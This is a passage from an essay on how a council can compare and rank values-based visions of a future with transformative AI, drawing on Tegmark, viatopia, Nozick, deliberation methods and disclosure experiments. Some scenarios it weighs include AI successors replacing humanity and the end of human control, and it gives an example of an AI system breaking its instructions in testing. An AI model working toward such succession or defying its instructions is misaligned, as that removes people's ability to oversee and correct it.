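The visions should differ in what they value. *What success looks like*, a collection of stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well, varies factual matters such as how fast AI improves and how many organisations build it. One reader objected that it skips the question of which goals the systems should have. The reader added that well-intentioned developers might solve the technical problems and then have no idea what to do with the result.

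Organisers should describe each vision in terms its supporters would accept. They can check this by showing the draft to a supporter and asking for corrections. If a draft calls a future without AI "stagnation", people will reject the word, and the organisers won't find out what people think of that future.

The factual assumptions should be the same in every vision where possible. If AI cures cancer in one vision and barely works in another, a preference for the first may only be a preference for curing cancer. But using the same facts throughout can be unfair to one side. Many people who want a ban on transformative AI think a catastrophe is quite likely, and a set of visions that puts the risk at 1% removes their main reason for a ban. The council could ask for rankings twice, once with a low risk and once with a high one.

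The set of visions should also include one in which the technology isn't built. Otherwise people who would prefer that can only choose between versions of something they don't want, and the organisers may then report their choices as support for the technology.

### What the existing sets leave out

The best-known set of visions is the twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a sentence. All twelve concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at everything. In five of them it coexists with people, in four someone or something prevents it (in one case, a first superintelligence that blocks any other), and in three humanity dies out.

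Two of the twelve differ in their values, but also in whether people live with superintelligence. In the "Libertarian Utopia", property rights keep the peace between humans and machines. In the "Egalitarian Utopia", people have abolished property and everybody has a guaranteed income. According to the website Innovation Vista's summary of the book, nobody builds superintelligence in the egalitarian scenario because nobody has an incentive to. Someone who prefers that scenario may care about equality, or may just not want to live with superintelligence.

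People who want to stop the technology deliberately have a worse choice. In "1984", a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, and in "Reversion", people return to a pre-technological, Amish-style life. No scenario in the set has voters in a modern democracy deciding against superintelligence. Some of the names are also loaded. Many people who want AI to stay under human control would not accept "Enslaved God" as a description of their aim.

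Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, reported the answers of the first 14,866 people to take the book's accompanying questionnaire. It asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The respondents chose to take part, so even a sample this large may not represent the public. Counting favourites also doesn't show which futures people find unacceptable. A future that 20% love and 80% dread could rank above one that nearly everybody could accept.

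People who work on AI safety tend to have one of four kinds of success in mind. Some want helper AIs that do what their users intend. Others expect AIs that act on their own judgement, and hope to give them good values. A third group wants to enhance human brains, and a fourth wants nobody to build transformative AI yet, or at all. These aims help people decide what research to do, but they leave largely open how people would live. A world of helper AIs could be a democracy or a dictatorship, depending on whose instructions the helpers follow. The groups also make different factual assumptions. People who favour helpers usually expect AI to improve more slowly than those who plan for autonomous systems do.

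*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the most detailed recent set. It sorts visions into five clusters:

- **Abundance.** AI makes everyone so much richer, and agreements so much easier to reach, that cooperating pays better than fighting.
- **Liberal pluralism.** Groups live by their own values, nobody may impose theirs on others, and anyone can leave.
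- **Waypoints.** Humanity avoids permanent choices until it understands more about what is good.
- **Cosmic bargains.** Humans accept a limited share of the universe in a deal with more powerful AI.
- **Preference extrapolation.** AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and helps to bring it about.

According to the post, these five visions are more like parts to combine than rivals to choose between. A society could use abundance to make pluralism affordable, for example, so asking people to pick only one would be a mistake. In the post's account, preferences among the visions also often depend on other beliefs. People who most fear criminals misusing AI accept more concentrated power, while those who most fear a permanent tyranny want power spread out, even if both groups value safety and freedom equally.

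The post deliberately covers only futures after AGI, so it excludes the option of not building it. It also leaves out religious and non-Western visions, and by its own account, most of the visions it covers ignore whether AI systems matter morally. It omits the view that humanity should hand the future over to AI successors because people disagree so strongly about whether that is a positive vision. That disagreement is a good reason for a council to include the view if it wants to find out where values differ.

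A longer list wouldn't necessarily help. *60+ Possible Futures* invites readers to estimate how likely each future is and to choose which to work towards. Its compiler offered to add any distinct scenario with at least a 0.01% chance. This rule makes sense for forecasting, but few people can rank sixty futures, and many of the sixty may express the same values.

### Four visions in one table

The council could start with the four visions below. All four assume that within twenty years companies could build AI that does almost every job better than people, that building it would carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, and that an international ban would hold if governments agreed on one.

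| | Shared abundance | Many communities | Worthy successors | A human world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is valued most | Health, wealth and free time for everyone | Freedom to live by rules one has chosen | The flourishing of minds, human or not | Human effort, and people's need for each other |
| Who decides | Elected governments, with advice from AI | Each community, as long as its members may leave | People at first, later the AI systems | Governments, through a treaty their voters support |
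| What happens to work | Machines do it, and people work if they like | Some communities automate it, others keep it | AI systems take over, including in science and politics | People keep doing most of it |
| Standing of AI systems | Tools | Members of some communities, tools in others | Heirs, with claims as strong as ours | Nobody makes systems that might have claims |
| Risk accepted | A 1% chance of catastrophe | The same 1%, and bad customs that outsiders may not stop | The same 1%, and the end of human control | Deaths from diseases that AI would have cured |
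| What counts as failure | A few owners keep the gains | Somebody traps people or imposes one way of life | The successors feel nothing, or suffer | Somebody builds the AI in secret, or policing the ban becomes oppressive |

"A human world" is a version of not building that is missing from Tegmark's set. Daniel would probably like it best, but "Many communities" might satisfy him too if his town could keep its jobs. Ruth would start with "Shared abundance". They may learn more from the last row than from the first, because people often find it easier to say what they couldn't bear than what they want. For example, a world in which AI systems flourish after the last humans have died peacefully could count as a success under "Worthy successors", but supporters of the other three visions would call it a disaster.

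The table also has to simplify the visions. For instance, supporters of "Shared abundance" disagree about whether AI systems could deserve rights, and the word "tools" hides this disagreement. The council could split the column if participants think this disagreement matters more than the differences between the other visions.

### Viatopia

*Mapping Positive Visions* contrasts "destinations", which specify how the future should look, with "generators", which specify a process for reaching good futures. Generators have value assumptions too, although they may seem fairer to people who disagree.

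Forethought's viatopia, proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill, is one of these. A society in viatopia has a good chance of reaching a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which fixes the destination now, and "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism would give too little guidance during the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems would come at once and people would have to decide which to tackle first.

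A footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* makes the definition exact. A society is a viatopia if

expected value of the society ≥ ½ × value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome

"Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a very well-informed observer would judge it today. Suppose that outcome is worth 100 and human extinction is worth 0. A society with a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of extinction has an expected value of 55, so it is a viatopia. A society certain to reach a pleasant future worth 45 is not a viatopia, though many people would much rather live in it.

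MacAskill would presumably reject the gamble, because he lists very low catastrophic risk as a possible feature of a viatopia. For people who think value can't be measured on such a scale, he also suggests a definition that requires a very low chance of an astronomically bad outcome. But his main definition lets a large enough chance of something wonderful make up for a large chance of losing everything. That is a value assumption about risk, like the thresholds in the council's debate.

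MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might contain begins with "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its people wanted. He adapts the idea from Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want. Forethought names material abundance, scientific and technological capability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and low catastrophic risk. MacAskill adds conditions for steering well: keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, letting better arguments win, and making these arrangements stable.

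Someone who wants "A human world" could object that technological capability is not useful for every purpose, since a society that has transformative AI has already lost what they wanted to keep. MacAskill could answer that people can own a technology without using it, and that his list is provisional. That answer works fairly well for wealth, which a community can give away, but less well for AI, because each town that declines to use it must still compete with those that do.

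Reflection isn't neutral either. Someone who believes that God has already revealed how people should live has little reason to keep the question open for centuries. She may still accept an open society as a compromise, because she would rather go on persuading people than see a rival creed win. MacAskill supports one because he thinks it is the best way to discover what is good. Longer reflection also may not lead to agreement, and his list doesn't cover who would decide when it had gone on long enough.

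Keeping options open also has drawbacks. People die while society waits, and if humans are about to lose their influence over events, waiting may leave them with fewer choices. MacAskill replies that with help from superintelligent AI, the reflection could take little calendar time. *Mapping Positive Visions* raises the harder problem that humanity may have to make large, irreversible decisions about world government or the use of AI before it is safe enough to reflect at leisure, and these are the decisions it meant to reflect on.

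Optionality and stability also conflict, because making the arrangements that keep the future open hard to overturn also makes them hard for later generations to change. The usual reply is that these arrangements could resemble a constitution, which is hard but not impossible to amend. This helps, but the harder they are to amend, the closer they come to being permanent. One of MacAskill's readers suggested instead never settling on an answer to how to live, even after eons. Optionality would then be an end in itself, and people would have to leave the question open even if they one day agreed on the answer.

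Even if every item on the list were sound, we could ask what right anyone has to choose the list. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticized an earlier book of MacAskill's on the grounds that he and the movement around him had claimed authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. That seems too strong a complaint about an essay, since anyone may publish a proposal, but it would be fair if companies or governments began to carry out the proposal without asking the people it affects. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that "we" could reach any useful consensus, and called that hope an intellectual utopianism of its own.

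### Nozick's framework for many utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick left the end open for a different reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are too different for one kind of community to be best for all of them. He asked readers to imagine that everyone could create a world and that its inhabitants could leave for another they preferred. A world would be stable only if nobody in it wanted to leave. In real life, he thought, the closest equivalent would be a framework in which people form their own communities and no one may force a vision on anyone else. A community could be strict or even communist, provided its members had joined freely and could leave.

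MacAskill mentions Nozick's framework as one possible viatopia, but he and Nozick want free choice for different reasons. In his own version, MacAskill expects people's free choices to make the best societies win out over time, whereas Nozick thinks people have a right to choose. If everyone freely moved into shallow and unhappy communities, MacAskill would have to conclude that the society had gone wrong. Nozick could deplore the result but would have no grounds for interfering.

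The framework assumes that freedom from imposed rules matters more than the good those rules could do. Nozick openly excluded what he called imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into a single pattern. He could welcome people who only want their own kind of community to exist somewhere. Daniel almost belongs to this second group, but he might also want to limit machines in the next town if they take his neighbours' customers.

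Critics have long replied that the right to leave means little to someone without money, a second language or friends elsewhere, and even less to a child. Nozick recognised the difficulty about children. A government could help by paying for people to move and making sure children learn about other ways to live. But it would then have to tax the communities, inspect their schools and overrule the ones that refuse, and no one could opt out of its authority. Liberal states already do this, but *Mapping Positive Visions* argues that it would be harder after AGI, because the enforcer might be much weaker than some of those it had to restrain, and because someone could design digital minds that never wished to leave, however bad their lives were.

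AI also creates risks that people can't escape by moving. If one community builds a system that could kill everyone, its neighbours bear the risk even though they never joined that community. So the framework needs at least one common rule about which systems communities may build, and the communities would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable before they could pursue their separate visions.

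### Q methodology

A vote on the four visions would show which is most popular but not why. Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, finds groups of people who see a subject in a similar way. The work has six steps:

1. Collect what people say about the subject in interviews, articles and meetings.
2. Choose a set of statements, often 40 to 60, that covers the range of opinion.
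3. Ask each participant to sort the statements from "least agree" to "most agree" on a grid with a fixed number of places in each column.
4. Correlate each participant's whole sort with everyone else's.
5. Use factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding patterns in correlations, to group participants whose sorts are alike.
6. Work out a typical sort for each group, and interview members about their reasons.

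The fixed grid forces people to choose between statements they like. Here is a small version with nine statements and two more council members, Tom and Grace. The grid has one place each at +2 and −2, two each at +1 and −1, and three at 0.

| Statement | Ruth | Tom | Daniel | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody should have to work for a living | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| People need others to depend on their work | −2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
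| A large gain can justify a small risk of catastrophe | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Voters should set the pace of AI | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| People should live by rules they choose themselves | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody should make machines that can suffer | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Our grandchildren should be able to undo our choices | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cures matter more than customs | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
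| Everyone should get an equal share of the gains | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

To compare two people, take the difference between their scores on each statement, square it and add up the squares. With this grid, the correlation is

r = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / 24

The sum is 8 for Ruth and Tom, so their correlation is 0.67. For Daniel and Grace it is 4, which gives 0.83. For Ruth and Daniel it is 42, which gives −0.75. With so few people, the two pairs are obvious without factor analysis.

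The members of each pair may vote differently. Tom put the freedom to choose one's own rules first, so he may prefer "Many communities" to Ruth's "Shared abundance". Grace might vote with Ruth if she expects care jobs to survive automation, a factual assumption that the statements don't cover. All four also gave +1 to letting their grandchildren undo today's choices. The council could build on that agreement, which a vote on the visions would not have shown.

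Q studies usually have a few dozen participants, whom researchers choose for variety, so the results can show that a point of view exists but not how common it is. The researchers also choose the statements and decide how many groups to report, and different choices might produce different groups.

### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a researcher on technology policy at the University of Sussex, developed multicriteria mapping in the late 1990s. He and Sue Mayer first used it with twelve people who disagreed about genetically modified crops. Each participant judges the same basic options by criteria of their own, usually in an interview:

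1. The researcher presents the options, and the participant may add others.
2. The participant names the criteria that matter to them, and may rule out any option that breaks a principle.
3. For each criterion, the participant gives every remaining option a pessimistic and an optimistic score, and explains the difference.
4. The participant gives each criterion a weight.
5. Software multiplies scores by weights and adds up the results. The participant looks at the ranking and can revise any step.
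6. The researcher compares participants to find out which differences in scores or weights lead to different rankings.

Suppose Ruth rules out "Worthy successors" because she won't accept a future that might have no people in it. She scores the other three visions from 0 to 100 on three criteria. To keep the example short, each score shown is the midpoint of her pessimistic and optimistic scores.

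| | Free time | Safety | A say in decisions | Total with weights 50/30/20 | Total with weights 30/50/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abundance | 90 | 40 | 40 | **65** | 55 |
| Many communities | 60 | 50 | 80 | 61 | 59 |
| A human world | 20 | 90 | 60 | 49 | **63** |

The first total for "Shared abundance" is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 = 65. When Ruth moves 20 percentage points of weight from free time to safety, the order reverses, although she hasn't changed her mind about what any of the visions would be like. If she keeps 20% for a say in decisions and divides the other 80% between free time and safety, "A human world" comes first when free time gets less than 35%, "Many communities" when it gets between 35% and 40%, and "Shared abundance" when it gets more than 40%. Few people know their weights that precisely, so Ruth should be wary of calling any of the three her settled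 preference.

Uncertainty about facts can have the same effect. If Ruth's scores for the safety of "Shared abundance" range from 10 to 70, that vision's total with the first set of weights ranges from 56 to 74. At the low end it falls behind "Many communities", which scores 61. The council can then see whether it would help her more to ask an expert about safety or to think harder about how much safety matters to her.

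A weight such as "Safety counts for 30%" also has no clear meaning until Ruth says what 0 and 100 stand for. If 0 means a few more accidents, 30% may be more than enough, but if it means extinction, 30% is probably far too low. Adding up the scores lets plenty of free time make up for very little safety, just as an ordinary average lets high scores offset low ones in tests of AGI. Ruth can avoid this only by ruling an option out, as she did with "Worthy successors".

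The two methods work well together. A council could begin with Q methodology to find out which values divide people, use the results to revise its four visions, and then map how a smaller group, perhaps a citizens' panel, ranks them. Neither method determines whose ranking should prevail.

### When the table itself is the problem

Both methods, like the table of visions, need categories that somebody chose in advance. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that such categories can exclude people even when organisers invite a wide range of values. He calls it "ontological flattening" when meanings that depend on place, history and dispute are turned into a fixed technical category that passes for neutral and is hard to challenge.

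One of Mushkani's examples is a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped to train an AI system to draw inclusive public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to turn these into training data. The trained system's images did better than the original's in later comparisons, but many answers were still neutral. Mushkani notes that a neutral answer might mean that an image was ambiguous, that it had balanced strengths and weaknesses, or that people disagreed. A method that learns from which image people preferred makes little use of these differences.

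The table of visions could exclude people in a similar way. Its third row treats work as a separate part of life. In some communities, fishing, cooking for elders and preparing a ceremony are all part of being a relative, so a question about "work" breaks up what people there value. The second row is about who decides, and seems to call for an answer about people, governments or machines. Someone who believes that the living hold the land in trust for their ancestors may have nowhere to write that down. The existing sets of visions make such gaps likely. *Mapping Positive Visions*, for example, acknowledges that its visions come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism and related circles.

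A defender of the table can reply that people who must decide together need a common format, and that seven thousand words from each participant would exclude everyone without the time to read them. Mushkani accepts that simplification is often necessary, and calls it flattening only when four conditions hold: the concept is contested, it has been fixed in a restricted category, the result hides disagreement or context, and those affected have no real power to challenge the category. The council's table meets the first two conditions once it is drawn up, but whether it meets the other two depends on how the council uses it.

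So the council could ask participants to describe a good future in their own words before they see the table, and keep these descriptions beside it. It could accept "this question doesn't fit" as an answer, and require a named official to respond to every request for a new row. It would have to limit new rows, because if everyone added rows that only they could fill in, the visions couldn't be compared. Mushkani would also let organisers exclude claims that deny other people equal standing, provided they give their reasons and allow an appeal.

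The evidence for these remedies is thin. Mushkani's three cases all concern images of streets and public spaces and come from studies he worked on himself, and he says nobody has yet shown that his framework improves decisions. His argument is a good reason to suspect that a fixed table will miss something, but a council can't use it to estimate how much. The council could find out with little effort by asking people to rank the visions before and after they get a chance to change the rows.

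## What experiments show about stating values openly

Once the council has compared its visions, the next step is for Ruth, Daniel and the other members to state the values behind their own views. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect this openness to improve decisions often but not always, though the closest controlled experiments come from outside AI. Some test whether people still trust an adviser who discloses her values. Others test whether patients make better choices after working out what matters to them, or whether managers make better decisions after challenging each other's assumptions. The results are encouraging for patients and managers and mixed for advisers.

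### Trust in an adviser

An expert who tells the council that she cares most about economic growth may seem honest or biased. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) ran two online experiments, reported in *Values in environmental research*, to find out which reaction is more common. Both concerned bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and food can linings. Scientists disagree about whether it harms people.

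In the first experiment, 494 American adults saw the final slide of a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence. The slide concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. Spence also named either economic growth or public health as a top national priority, or said nothing about priorities. Each participant saw one of the six versions at random, then rated Spence from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including competence and honesty.

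Spence's average rating fell by 0.75 points when he disclosed that he put growth first and by 0.31 when he disclosed that he put health first. On a second scale, with items such as whether he would report all sides fairly to Congress, his rating fell by 0.89 and 0.46. His conclusion affected ratings more than his disclosure did, as participants rated him 1.05 points higher when he said that BPA was harmful.

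Elliott and colleagues also asked participants whether they would put growth or health first. The table shows how much each disclosure changed Spence's rating, compared with a Spence who reached the same conclusion but disclosed nothing. Only the figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Spence's priority and conclusion | Participants who favour growth | Participants who favour health |
|---|---|---|
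| Growth; BPA is harmless | **−0.82** | **−1.16** |
| Growth; BPA is harmful | 0.01 | **−0.79** |
| Health; BPA is harmless | −0.35 | −0.04 |
| Health; BPA is harmful | −0.34 | **−0.63** |

Even people who shared Spence's priority rated him lower when his conclusion fit that priority. They didn't do so when his conclusion went against it, perhaps because they saw less reason to suspect wishful thinking. However, the smallest of these groups had about 30 people for each version of the slide, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

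In the second experiment, with 482 other people, Spence recommended stricter or looser rules on BPA instead of assessing the evidence. Putting growth first lowered his rating by 0.55 points, while putting health first made no measurable difference. No group rated him lower for a priority it shared. People may therefore accept values more readily in a recommendation than in a report on the evidence, where many think values don't belong. No group in either experiment rated Spence significantly higher for disclosing his values.

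In October 2021 two other researchers repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults and a different rating scale. Disclosure lowered Spence's rating by an average of only 0.12 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.04), compared with 0.52 in the same analysis of the 2017 data. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the pandemic had accustomed Americans to hearing scientists speak up for public health.

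| Finding in 2017 | Result in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure lowers a scientist's standing on average | Not found |
| People think better of a scientist who shares their values | Not found, once the analysis allowed for which value he disclosed |
| A scientist who puts health first does better than one who puts growth first | Found |
| A scientist who finds harm does better than one who finds none | Found |
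| A conclusion against the scientist's own values protects him | Not tested |
| Values do less damage in a recommendation | Not tested |

The average in the first row combines different results, and the difference matters to anyone with an unpopular view. In 2021 Spence scored about 5.05 when he disclosed nothing, about 5.3 when he put health first and about 4.6 when he put growth first. Disclosure seems to have helped him slightly when he named the more popular value and hurt him when he named the less popular one. A council that asks its advisers to disclose their values can expect the same, and the chair may have to remind members that an adviser can dislike regulation and still read the evidence correctly.

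### Later studies of scientists who take sides

An adviser can recommend a means to a given goal, which philosophers call an instrumental value judgement, or say what the goal should be, which is a categorical one. Many scientists think that making categorical judgements oversteps their role. *The Communication of Value Judgements and its Effects on Climate Scientists* (2022) describes two tests of whether the public agrees. In the first, 367 people in German-speaking Switzerland read a tweet by a fictional Professor Keller. In one version, Keller called higher carbon taxes an effective climate policy. In the other, Keller said that the world's climate goals were too weak and urged the government to go further.

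Readers of the two versions trusted Keller about equally, with averages of 4.35 and 4.22 on a six-point scale, although they found him slightly less objective in the second. Their trust depended much more on whether they already supported a carbon tax. A second study, with 819 people, also found that trust depended on support for the policy and not on the kind of value judgement. However, the researchers couldn't assign people's support at random, so some participants may have favoured the tax because they already trusted climate scientists.

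*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) found in the Netherlands that taking sides could make a scientist more credible. The researchers gave 996 people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which the scientist said what he believed, told readers to get rid of their tiles, admitted some uncertainty and mentioned that he had cleared his own garden. Readers found the second scientist more credible mainly because he seemed to care more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action. The researchers had deliberately picked a topic that few people dispute. They also changed several things at once, so the scientist's friendly tone may have helped him as much as his openness.

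One study, *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, concerns AI itself, though not a vision of transformative AI. American adults read a medical scientist's first-person account of the values that led the scientist to develop AI for diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent became more absorbed in the story and identified more with the scientist. Those who identified more also tended to hold beliefs that fitted the story, and people with those beliefs were more willing to talk about it. The study recommends that scientists share their altruistic motives rather than their credentials.

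This is good advice for winning an audience, but it should make the council careful. The head of an AI company who writes movingly about curing disease may persuade readers without offering evidence that the cures will come. Claims about someone's motives are also hard to check.

Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure improves decisions. A council should trust an adviser less when it learns that she owns shares in the company whose system she recommends. But members are mistaken if they trust an honest adviser less because they think proper science contains no values, and the remedy is to explain how values enter research. None of these experiments measured whether people trusted the advisers who deserved it. They also presented one speaker at a time, while a council discussing AI will hear from several who contradict each other.

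### Patients who work out what matters to them

A man with early prostate cancer can often choose between an operation and regular monitoring. The operation may remove the cancer but leave him incontinent or impotent. Monitoring avoids those side effects, but he has to live with a tumour that could grow. His doctors can tell him how likely each outcome is, but not how much he should mind it. Many hospitals offer patients like him a decision aid, a booklet or program that explains the options. Some include a values clarification exercise, in which the patient might rate how much each outcome matters to him.

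In *Clarifying Values* (2021), Holly Witteman and colleagues pooled 43 randomised trials of these exercises. Among patients who did an exercise, about four fewer in every hundred made a choice that conflicted with their stated values than among patients who had no exercise or only a general invitation to think about their values. Those who did an exercise also regretted their decisions slightly less. Multicriteria decision analysis matched choices to values better than other exercises did. It belongs to the same family of methods as the scores and weights Ruth used to rank her visions. The trials didn't clearly show that any kind of exercise was better than the others at reducing decisional conflict, which is how unsure and unsupported a person feels about a choice.

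A 2024 Cochrane review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covering 209 trials of decision aids, found larger effects. People who used an aid were about 1.75 times as likely as those who had usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. Their uncertainty about their values was also about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale. But decision aids supply facts as well as values exercises, and the facts may account for most of the effect. Witteman's figure of four in a hundred is probably a better guide to what stating values adds.

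Even that figure calls for some caution, because researchers usually judge whether a choice matches a patient's values from the patient's own ratings. A man already leaning towards the operation may rate a cure more highly to justify himself. His choice will then match his ratings more closely without being a better choice.

There is also evidence that putting reasons into words can make a choice worse. In 1993 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Some first had to write down why they liked or disliked each one. A few weeks later, those students were less happy with their posters than the others. Wilson proposed that people write down the reasons that are easiest to express and then choose based on them. The experiment doesn't show that the same happens with serious decisions, but Daniel might have the same difficulty. He can easily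 write "longer holidays", but it is harder to explain what he would lose if nobody in the town needed him, so his first list might leave out what he cares about most.

The medical trials apply best to what Ruth and Daniel do before they talk to anyone else. If the effect were the same size in a consultation of 1,000 residents, about 40 fewer would support a vision that conflicts with their own stated values, which could change the result of a close vote. But a patient chooses mainly for himself, from options that doctors have offered thousands of times, whereas the council would be choosing for other people and relying on disputed forecasts. The trials also give no reason to expect agreement. After thinking it through, Ruth and Daniel may find that they disagree more than they had supposed.

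### Groups that attack their own assumptions

In 1969 the management researcher Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry, a method he later developed with Ian Mitroff to stop managers from building plans on assumptions they had never examined. A typical version has four steps:

1. Half of the group proposes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it.
2. The other half replaces those assumptions with plausible opposites and builds a rival plan on them.
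3. The two halves debate.
4. The whole group decides which assumptions it accepts and writes a plan that fits them.

Devil's advocacy is simpler because the second half of the group criticises the first plan and its assumptions without having to propose alternatives.

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion, in which a group talks until everybody can accept a plan. Small groups of business students worked on the same company's problems, and judges rated the results. Groups using either adversarial method produced better recommendations and better assumptions than the discussion groups, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the discussion groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more fully, and were more willing to work together again.

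Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner found the same advantage in quality among experienced managers in 1989. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, devil's advocacy worked better than unchallenged expert advice. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. A council with only one evening could therefore start with devil's advocacy, which also takes less preparation, and save the full four steps for a plan whose assumptions nobody has written down.

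Both methods ask people to argue for views they may not hold. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed led others to think of more original ideas than someone who played devil's advocate. The council has an advantage because Daniel really does disagree. If every member likes the same vision, it would be better to invite a resident who doesn't than to assign somebody to argue against it.

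These results apply only partly to AI. The students all wanted the company to do well, so a judge could mark their plans against that aim. They were mostly testing factual assumptions, such as those about markets and competitors. The council can use the same method to test Ruth's premise that incomes will hold up. But if the council reverses her premise that a life without compulsory work is better, no judge can say which of the two resulting plans deserves the higher mark. The debate can, however, show Ruth which parts of her plan depend on that premise, and whether she still accepts it after hearing a serious case for the opposite.

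The loss of satisfaction would also matter more to the council than it did to the students, because Ruth and Daniel will go on living in the same town, while the students could forget about the company afterward. If a decision is better partly because people accept it as fair, a method that improves the plan but makes people less willing to accept it also makes the decision worse in that respect. Some groups can agree on a measure without stating their values, so a council shouldn't make people discuss differences that don't affect the decision.

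It also helps if people state their values before they say which option they prefer. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2010 that when people learned at the start of a discussion which option the others preferred, they paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions. In their tasks one option was objectively best, which isn't true of the council's visions. Still, Ruth can say that she values free time without yet saying which vision she supports, and the others will have more reason to listen to the rest of the discussion.

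### When disclosure gives people nothing to choose

Elabbar's objection, that lay people often can't turn a disclosed value choice into an alternative of their own, came from his study of the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The writers of those reports have limited space, so they must choose which true statements and charts to include. An accurate summary may still leave out what matters most to a poor country. According to the 2024 paper, 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers come from developed nations.

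Suppose the writers explained in a note how they had divided emissions between the countries that make goods and the countries that buy them. After reading it, a farmers' union in Kenya might suspect that the method was unfair, but it would need specialists in carbon accounting to propose another method and find out what difference it would make.

The same can happen with AI. An inspector might test a system 200 times before the town adopts it, and find that it clearly breaks its instructions in 6 runs and may break them in another 14. If she counts all 20 as failures, she will report a failure rate of 10%, but if she counts only the clear ones, she will report 3%. The council has agreed to reject any system that fails more than 5% of the time, so her way of counting decides whether it rejects this one.

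If she writes only that she puts safety first, the council learns her priority but nothing about the 14 runs. Participants who saw Dr Spence's slide likewise learned his priority but couldn't tell whether it had affected his conclusion. This may be one reason disclosure never clearly raised his standing in the 2017 experiments, although nobody has tested a fuller slide.

The inspector could give both rates and describe a few of the unclear runs. This would answer much of Elabbar's objection, because a council member who knows nothing about AI could see what each way of counting leads to. It wouldn't answer the whole objection, because the inspector would still choose which alternatives to work out. A nurse on the council might read the 14 descriptions and say that four would be dangerous in a hospital and the other ten only a nuisance. That would give a third rate, 5%, which the inspector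 hadn't thought of and at which the system would just pass.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply the objection to definitions of AGI, since technical experts write most of these and the effects of their choices are complicated, so they ask for participation as well as openness. They cite Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, who argue that researchers studying concepts such as health and well-being shouldn't rely on their own values when their results affect whole communities. Alexandrova and Fabian say those values should first go through a political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research.

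The objection is weaker against simple value assumptions. Nobody needs training to understand Ruth's view that life would be better without compulsory work, or to suggest a different one. The objection applies mainly to weights, thresholds and ways of counting that are hidden in technical work. Participation is a sensible reply in those cases, as the nurse's suggestion illustrates, but it has drawbacks. People need time and patient explanations, and organisers can listen politely and then change nothing. This part of the 2024 paper's case also rests on argument alone.

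### What to disclose, when and in what form

Advisers should disclose the value choices that could change their recommendation, along with any money or position they stand to gain. Listing everything an adviser believes would make the few choices that matter hard to find. If the premise-replacement test shows that replacing a value doesn't change the conclusion, the report can omit that value. Participants need to state only the values they want the council to weigh, and no one should have to reveal their religion or politics to be heard. An adviser whose conclusion goes against her own values should say so, since this may help the audience believe her, although only the 2017 experiments support that advice.

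Participants should write down their values privately before hearing anyone else's, and return to the list a few days later in case the first version contains only what was easy to say. They should share these lists before saying which vision they prefer. Advisers should keep their report on the evidence separate from their recommendation. They can explain each technical choice where it affects a figure, and save their broader priorities for the recommendation, where people seem to mind them less.

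The most useful form is a sentence that names the choice, gives the reason for it and says what would follow from a different one:

| Too vague to use | Something the council can use |
|---|---|
| "I put safety first." | "I counted 14 unclear runs as failures because I would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger. Without them, the rate is 3% instead of 10%." |
| "I believe in progress." | "I gave free time a weight of 50% and safety 30%. If you swap them, 'A human world' comes first instead of 'Shared abundance'." |
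| "I care about working people." | "I would keep some jobs for people even if services cost more. If you prefer lower prices, this part of my argument shouldn't persuade you." |

Before a meeting, the organisers can show each disclosure to two or three residents and ask what they would conclude if they held a different value. If the residents can't tell, the adviser should work out more alternatives, either alone or with them.

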